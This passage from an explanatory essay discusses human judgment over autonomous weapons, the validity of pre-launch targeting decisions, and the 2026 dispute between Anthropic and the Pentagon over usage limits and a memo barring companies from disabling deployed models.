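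The analogy is weaker when the enemy interferes. A subordinate can notice that the situation no longer fits the order and stop, as Petrov did when he doubted the missile warning, but a machine with a false position or a wrong label may have no sign that anything has changed.

According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. A commander can exercise this judgment before launch, when deciding where to send the weapon and what it may attack, so an unsupervised weapon can meet the standard. A rule requiring human control throughout the mission would exclude such a weapon, along with many ordinary guided missiles.

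Much of the dispute is about how long a decision made before launch remains valid. It may still be valid at impact if a missile flies for four minutes, but when a drone searches all day among enemies who are trying to deceive it, the commander's information could be out of date within the first hour.

AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets in future, but only if people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That confidence requires good prediction of what the AI will do, so it matters how well these systems have been tested against an enemy.

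### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over who should set limits on the models' use. According to AP, Anthropic asked for a contract that ruled out using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. According to a later headline on C4ISRNET's site, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

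According to AP, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides whether a person must stay involved. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons, whatever the Pentagon's own tests showed. Hegseth's terms left the limits to the law and the department's policies, including Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide how it fights, but its approach relies more on the kind of tests and audits that the GAO found unevenly supported.

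Anthropic's condition might also have covered less than it appears to. If the contract followed the directive's definitions, a missile that a person aims at a particular tank would not count as "fully autonomous", so the ban would allow it even if no one could recall or correct it after launch.

Trump backed the Pentagon in his June memorandum. Crowell & Moring report that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also bars companies from disabling models that are already deployed. An army has good reason not to depend on a switch that a company controls, particularly one that an intruder might learn to use. But a model's developers may be the first to discover a dangerous flaw in it. Under this rule they can warn the military,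 and the government decides whether to switch the model off.
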